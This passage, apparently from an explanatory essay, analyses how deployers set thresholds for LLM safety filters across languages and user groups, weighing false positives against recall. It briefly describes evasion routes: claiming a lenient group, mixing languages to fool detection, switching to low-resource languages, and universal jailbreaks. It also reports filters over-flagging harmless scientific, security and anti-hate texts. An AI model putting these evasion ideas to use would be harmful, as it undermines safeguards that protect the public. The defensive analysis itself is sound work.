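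The guarantee also depends on live traffic resembling the sample. Gao had set two other monitors for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, but their rates in the test were 18.7% and 20.0%. A deployer should therefore set aside some harmless traffic for a final check, and repeat the check whenever the product gains a new kind of user.

### A wide first stage and a strict second one

In a two-stage design, a lightweight filter flags messages broadly and a stronger one decides which to block. The overall false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the first stage escalates, multiplied by the share of those that the second stage blocks. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, these shares are about 5.5% and 0.9%. The second stage can't catch an attack that never reaches it, so an engineer should choose the first threshold for recall and the second to fit the error budget.

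Cunningham and colleagues did this in an intermediate version with two classifiers. They set the first to flag the vast majority of attacks their own testers had collected, which meant escalating about 10% of traffic. They set the second to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. The table compares this version with their other systems.

| System | Computation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
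|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are very large. The evidence on security is weaker, because one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate higher than the oldest system's. The probe design also refused slightly more traffic than the two-classifier design it replaced.

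The probe may shift false positives towards scientists. When Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the separate classifiers to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. The second stage doesn't fully correct this because its final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%, so a chemist's question with a very high probe score is still more likely to be flagged.

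Kramár and colleagues' design sends a case to a language model only when the probe's result is uncertain. The combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when about 8% of cases went to Flash, although the margins of error were wide. But Flash alone flagged 14.1% of the harmless security questions, about twice the probe's rate. The weighted error hardly reflects this difference because those questions have so little weight. A security engineer's harmless questions could therefore be flagged more often when Flash decides.

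### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a filter's scores for harmless messages are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in each group, and average 0 for group A and 0.5 for group B. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of A's harmless messages and 3.4% of B's. Raising B's threshold by 0.5, to 2.83, lowers B's rate to 1%.

How this affects recall depends on how B's harmful messages score. A's harmful messages average 3, and the threshold of 2.33 catches 75% of them. B's might also score 0.5 higher than A's, averaging 3.5, or they might average 3 like A's.

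| Group and average score of its harmful messages | Threshold | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3 | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| B, 3.5 | 2.33 | 3.4% | 88% |
| B, 3.5 | 2.83 | 1% | 75% |
| B, 3 | 2.33 | 3.4% | 75% |
| B, 3 | 2.83 | 1% | 57% |

If B's harmful messages average 3.5, the filter separates harmful from harmless messages equally well in both groups, but all of B's scores are half a point too high. A separate threshold corrects this completely. If B's harmful messages average 3, its harmless and harmful scores are closer together, so no threshold can give B both a 1% false-positive rate and 75% recall. Only a better classifier will help in that case.

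Ranking quality, the usual measure of a filter, makes these cases look more alike than they are. Within group B, it is 0.983 when the average is 3.5 and 0.961 when the average is 3, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate differs by 18 points. An engineer should compare the groups' recall at the false-positive rate the stack will use.

When all of B's scores are too high, separate thresholds can even catch more harmful messages than a shared threshold does, for the same number of false positives. Suppose B sends a tenth of the harmless messages and a tenth of the harmful ones. A shared threshold of 2.33 flags 1.23% of all harmless messages and catches 76.2% of the harmful ones. Separate thresholds that flag 1.23% of each group's harmless messages catch 77.4%. Raising the threshold for B misses some harmful messages, but it also avoids enough false positives to allow a lower threshold for A,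 which catches more harmful messages than are missed in B.

Using one threshold for everyone treats groups unequally when it blocks one group's messages on weaker evidence. If B's harmful messages average 3.5 and both groups send harmful messages equally rarely, a message from B that scores 2.33 is about 4.5 times less likely to be harmful than a message from A with the same score.

### Which case real filters are in

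Scores often shift between languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared how confident 25 models were in their answers with how often they were right. Thresholds that limited errors to 5% of accepted answers in English allowed 10% in Tamil, even though the models accepted fewer answers in Tamil. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), the threshold that kept errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages, with English at 0.52. Neither study tested safety filters, but a filter that relies on a model's confidence could easily have the same problem.

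In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found that three open chat models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of online text, such as English and Chinese, but 43.9% in six languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. They then scored each request with a probe trained only on the ten well-supported languages. Harmful requests in the other six scored lower than usual, but most still scored above harmless ones. One or two harmful and harmless examples in one of these six languages were often enough to find a clearly better threshold for it.

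Here the correction lowers the threshold to catch harm that a shared threshold misses, but it may not also achieve a low false-positive rate. Ranking quality was above 0.85 in most languages, but with bell-shaped scores like those in the worked example, a ranking quality of 0.85 allows only about 19% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. A handful of examples is also too few to confirm such a rate, because doing so takes 299 harmless examples.

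False positives caused by particular words need a better classifier. The toxicity model that Ghimire tested gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a score of 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim man 0.90. With a threshold of 0.70, the filter flags only the second sentence. A separate threshold for Muslim users wouldn't fix this, because anyone could have written either sentence. Similarly, a threshold high enough to pass reclaimed slurs would also pass a great deal of real abuse, and other messages from the people who use them may never have needed a higher threshold.

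Some false positives aren't tied to any group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, one language model flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech in order to oppose it. The errors were spread evenly across the groups that the texts mentioned, so group thresholds wouldn't help the people who report and argue against abuse. The model's explanations correctly identified the quotations, but it flagged the texts anyway because of the quoted words. The remedy is to train on harmless quotations, just as training on harmless translations helped *HaloGuard 1.0* with non-Latin scripts.

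### Four rules compared

The next table applies four rules to the worked example. The last two columns give B's recall if its harmful messages average 3.5 and if they average 3.

| Rule | A's harmless flagged | B's harmless flagged | A's harmful caught | B's caught, average 3.5 | B's caught, average 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 2.33 | 1% | 3.4% | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| One threshold, raised until no group exceeds 1% | 0.23% | 1% | 57% | 75% | 57% |
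| Separate thresholds, equal false-positive rates | 1% | 1% | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Separate thresholds, no group above 2% | 1% | 2% | 75% | 83% | 67% |

Raising one threshold for everyone doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group, but it lowers recall for A to protect B. A deployer could equalize false-positive rates by lowering A's threshold until A's rate was also 3.4%, so equal rates, though they sound fairest, can be reached without helping B.

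A cap on the worst group's false positive rate is usually the better rule, because blocking more of A's messages never helps to meet it. The cap also lets the deployer keep some recall where the filter is weak. As Gao points out, an overall budget can't replace the cap, because limiting the average doesn't limit each group's rate.

Separate thresholds are most practical when set by language, because software can usually detect the language of a text without information about the writer. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) describes how to set them for detectors of watermarks, the hidden patterns that mark machine-written text. For each language, the engineer scores text that should not be flagged and sets the threshold so that only the target share of it scores higher. A shared threshold is calculated the same way from all languages pooled, so it can meet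 the target overall but miss it in many of the languages.

Each language needs its own sample, which must contain 299 harmless messages for a 1% cap at 95% confidence. With samples of that size in eleven languages, the chance that at least one threshold is too low is up to 43%. To be 95% confident about all eleven at once, the deployer needs 537 messages in each, or about 5,900 in total. If a language has fewer messages, the best option may be to use a similar language's threshold until more arrive.

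A gentler alternative is to correct the scores instead of the thresholds. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* used 500 examples per language to rescale each model's confidence, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell only from 4.1% to 2.9%. This kind of rescaling doesn't change which answers are right, and it can't separate harmful from harmless messages that have the same score.

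### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

A deployer might want a flag to be equally likely to be correct in every group (equal precision) and harmless people in every group to face the same risk of being flagged (equal false-positive rates). If the groups send different shares of harmful messages, a filter can't achieve both along with equal recall unless it makes no false positives or catches no harmful messages.

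The precision formula shows why. Solved for the false-positive rate $f$, with $p$ for the harmful share of a group's messages, $r$ for recall and $c$ for precision, it becomes

$$f=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot r\cdot\frac{1-c}{c}$$

If recall $r$ and precision $c$ are the same for both groups but the share of harmful messages $p$ differs, the false-positive rate $f$ has to differ. Suppose one message in 10,000 from group A is harmful and one in 1,000 from group B. With 75% recall and a 1% false-positive rate for both groups, 0.7% of the flags on A and 7% of the flags on B are correct. To lower B's precision to A's at the same recall, the filter would have to flag 10% of B's harmless messages. People in B who had done nothing wrong would then be blocked ten times as often as those in A because of what others in their group sent.

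Researchers first worked this out for scores that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had criticised one such tool because its false-positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the tool's defenders answered that its scores predicted reoffending equally accurately for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when reoffending rates differ, a tool can't satisfy all of these fairness criteria at once. Chouldechova argues that differences in error rates like those ProPublica found follow directly from applying a tool without predictive bias to groups that reoffend at different rates.

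Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Among people with a given score, the same share in each group turn out to be positive, and the score equals that share.
- People who are negative have the same average score in each group.
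- People who are positive have the same average score in each group.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Satisfying them approximately requires coming close to one of those cases. The proof applies to any method of scoring, including human judgement, so better engineering can remove the conflict only by making prediction nearly perfect.

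Separate thresholds don't always equalise precision either. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) showed that no general method can equalise precision by adjusting the output of a calibrated classifier (one that satisfies the first condition). Using a different threshold for each group can equalise it for some well-behaved classifiers.

Hardt, Price and Srebro propose fairness criteria based on error rates in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. One requires that people who deserve the good outcome have the same chance of getting it in every group. For a safety filter, that means equal false-positive rates. They show how to adjust any existing predictor to meet their criteria if the deployer knows people's groups. They add that this shifts the burden of poor classification to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to improve the classifier.

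That incentive exists for safety filters, but it is incomplete. In the worked example where B's harmful messages average 3, equal false-positive rates reduce recall on B's messages to 57%. The missed messages may hurt the deployer's reputation, but they could also be abuse aimed at other members of B. Equalising recall as well would mean deliberately making the filter worse for A, which wouldn't protect B.

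For ordinary blocking, the false-positive rate is the better measure to compare across groups, because it describes the risk to someone who has done nothing wrong. Precision matters more when a flag leads to a warning or a ban on an account. A deployer can set a minimum precision that every group's flags must reach before any penalty, without trying to make precision equal across groups. Both measures depend on correct labels. If annotators mistake a dialect for abuse, the share of harmful messages among its speakers will look higher than it is.

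### Legal limits and switching groups

Separate thresholds can be legally risky even when they are meant to remove a disadvantage. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, though this rule doesn't generally cover chat filters. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. A deployer would need legal advice before inferring a user's dialect to set a threshold.

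Thresholds by language or topic are easier to defend than thresholds by demographic group, though language can stand in for national origin. Retraining the classifier avoids most of the problem, because the live filter doesn't need any information about who is writing. The deployer may still need group data to test the classifier.

Attackers can also look for the most lenient threshold. Suppose a platform lets users state their group in a profile and applies a threshold of 2.83 to group B. If an attacker from A claims to belong to B and sends the same harmful messages as before, with an average score of 3, the filter's recall on them drops from 75% to 57%.

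If the threshold instead depends on the text, the attacker has to change the text, which may also change the score. If writing in B's language raises the scores of harmful messages by 0.5, the higher threshold still catches 75% of them. An attacker could try to fool the language detector by wrapping an English request in a few Swahili sentences. The deployer could apply the strictest threshold to mixed messages, but this would produce more false positives for the many people who mix languages every day. Scoring each part of a message against its own language's threshold seems better, although the language of a short passage is hard to identify.

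A shared threshold doesn't prevent people from evading filters by switching languages. Aziz and colleagues found that switching to a language with little online text already halved the models' refusals of harmful requests. A lower threshold for those languages would make switching less useful.

### When one miss could be catastrophic

Some people would accept false positives that fall unevenly across groups if a single miss could contribute to mass deaths. *Constitutional Classifiers* justifies strict filters for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on the grounds that a non-expert who gets reliable, detailed answers to most of the questions in a weapons project could do what previously took an expert. A toxicologist's inconvenience seems minor compared with that risk.

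The argument is strongest when attackers can choose how to write. They will pick the group or language in which the filter catches the least, so the lowest recall matters more than the average. If B's harmful messages have an average score of 3, keeping recall at 75% in both groups means flagging 3.4% of B's harmless messages. Setting both groups' false positive rates to 1% would leave B's recall at 57%, which attackers could exploit. Without a better classifier, the deployer has to choose between more false positives for B and more risk for everyone.

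But the same argument does not support uneven false positive rates when all of B's scores are simply too high. In that case, separate thresholds keep recall at 75% in both groups, and B's extra false positives under a shared threshold do not improve protection where it is weakest. A deployer who appeals to catastrophic risk therefore needs to show that the extra false positives strengthen the weakest protection.

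Because a weapons project takes many questions, a filter can miss more of them and still be likely to stop a careless attacker. If an attacker needed eight answers and the filter judged each request independently, the chance of getting all eight would be about one in 60,000 at 75% recall and one in 800 at 57%. But a skilled attacker may find a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a field and is the main concern of *Constitutional Classifiers*. The filter's misses are then no longer independent, so the chances can't be multiplied this way and the need for many answers doesn't justify lower recall.

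It is better to accept the strict filter and ask who should bear the burden of its false positives. False positives on questions about toxins are hard to avoid because harmless and harmful requests share the same subject. A dialect or script has no such connection to weapons, so retraining can often reduce the false positives it triggers without letting more harmful requests through. Even when the subject makes false positives hard to avoid, the deployer can reduce the burden on each person by offering fallback answers and verified access, and by paying for quick human review.

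The deployer can also give the weapons layer its own cap on false positives for each group and report that layer's false positives separately. They then don't count toward the other layers' limit and aren't hidden in an average across layers.
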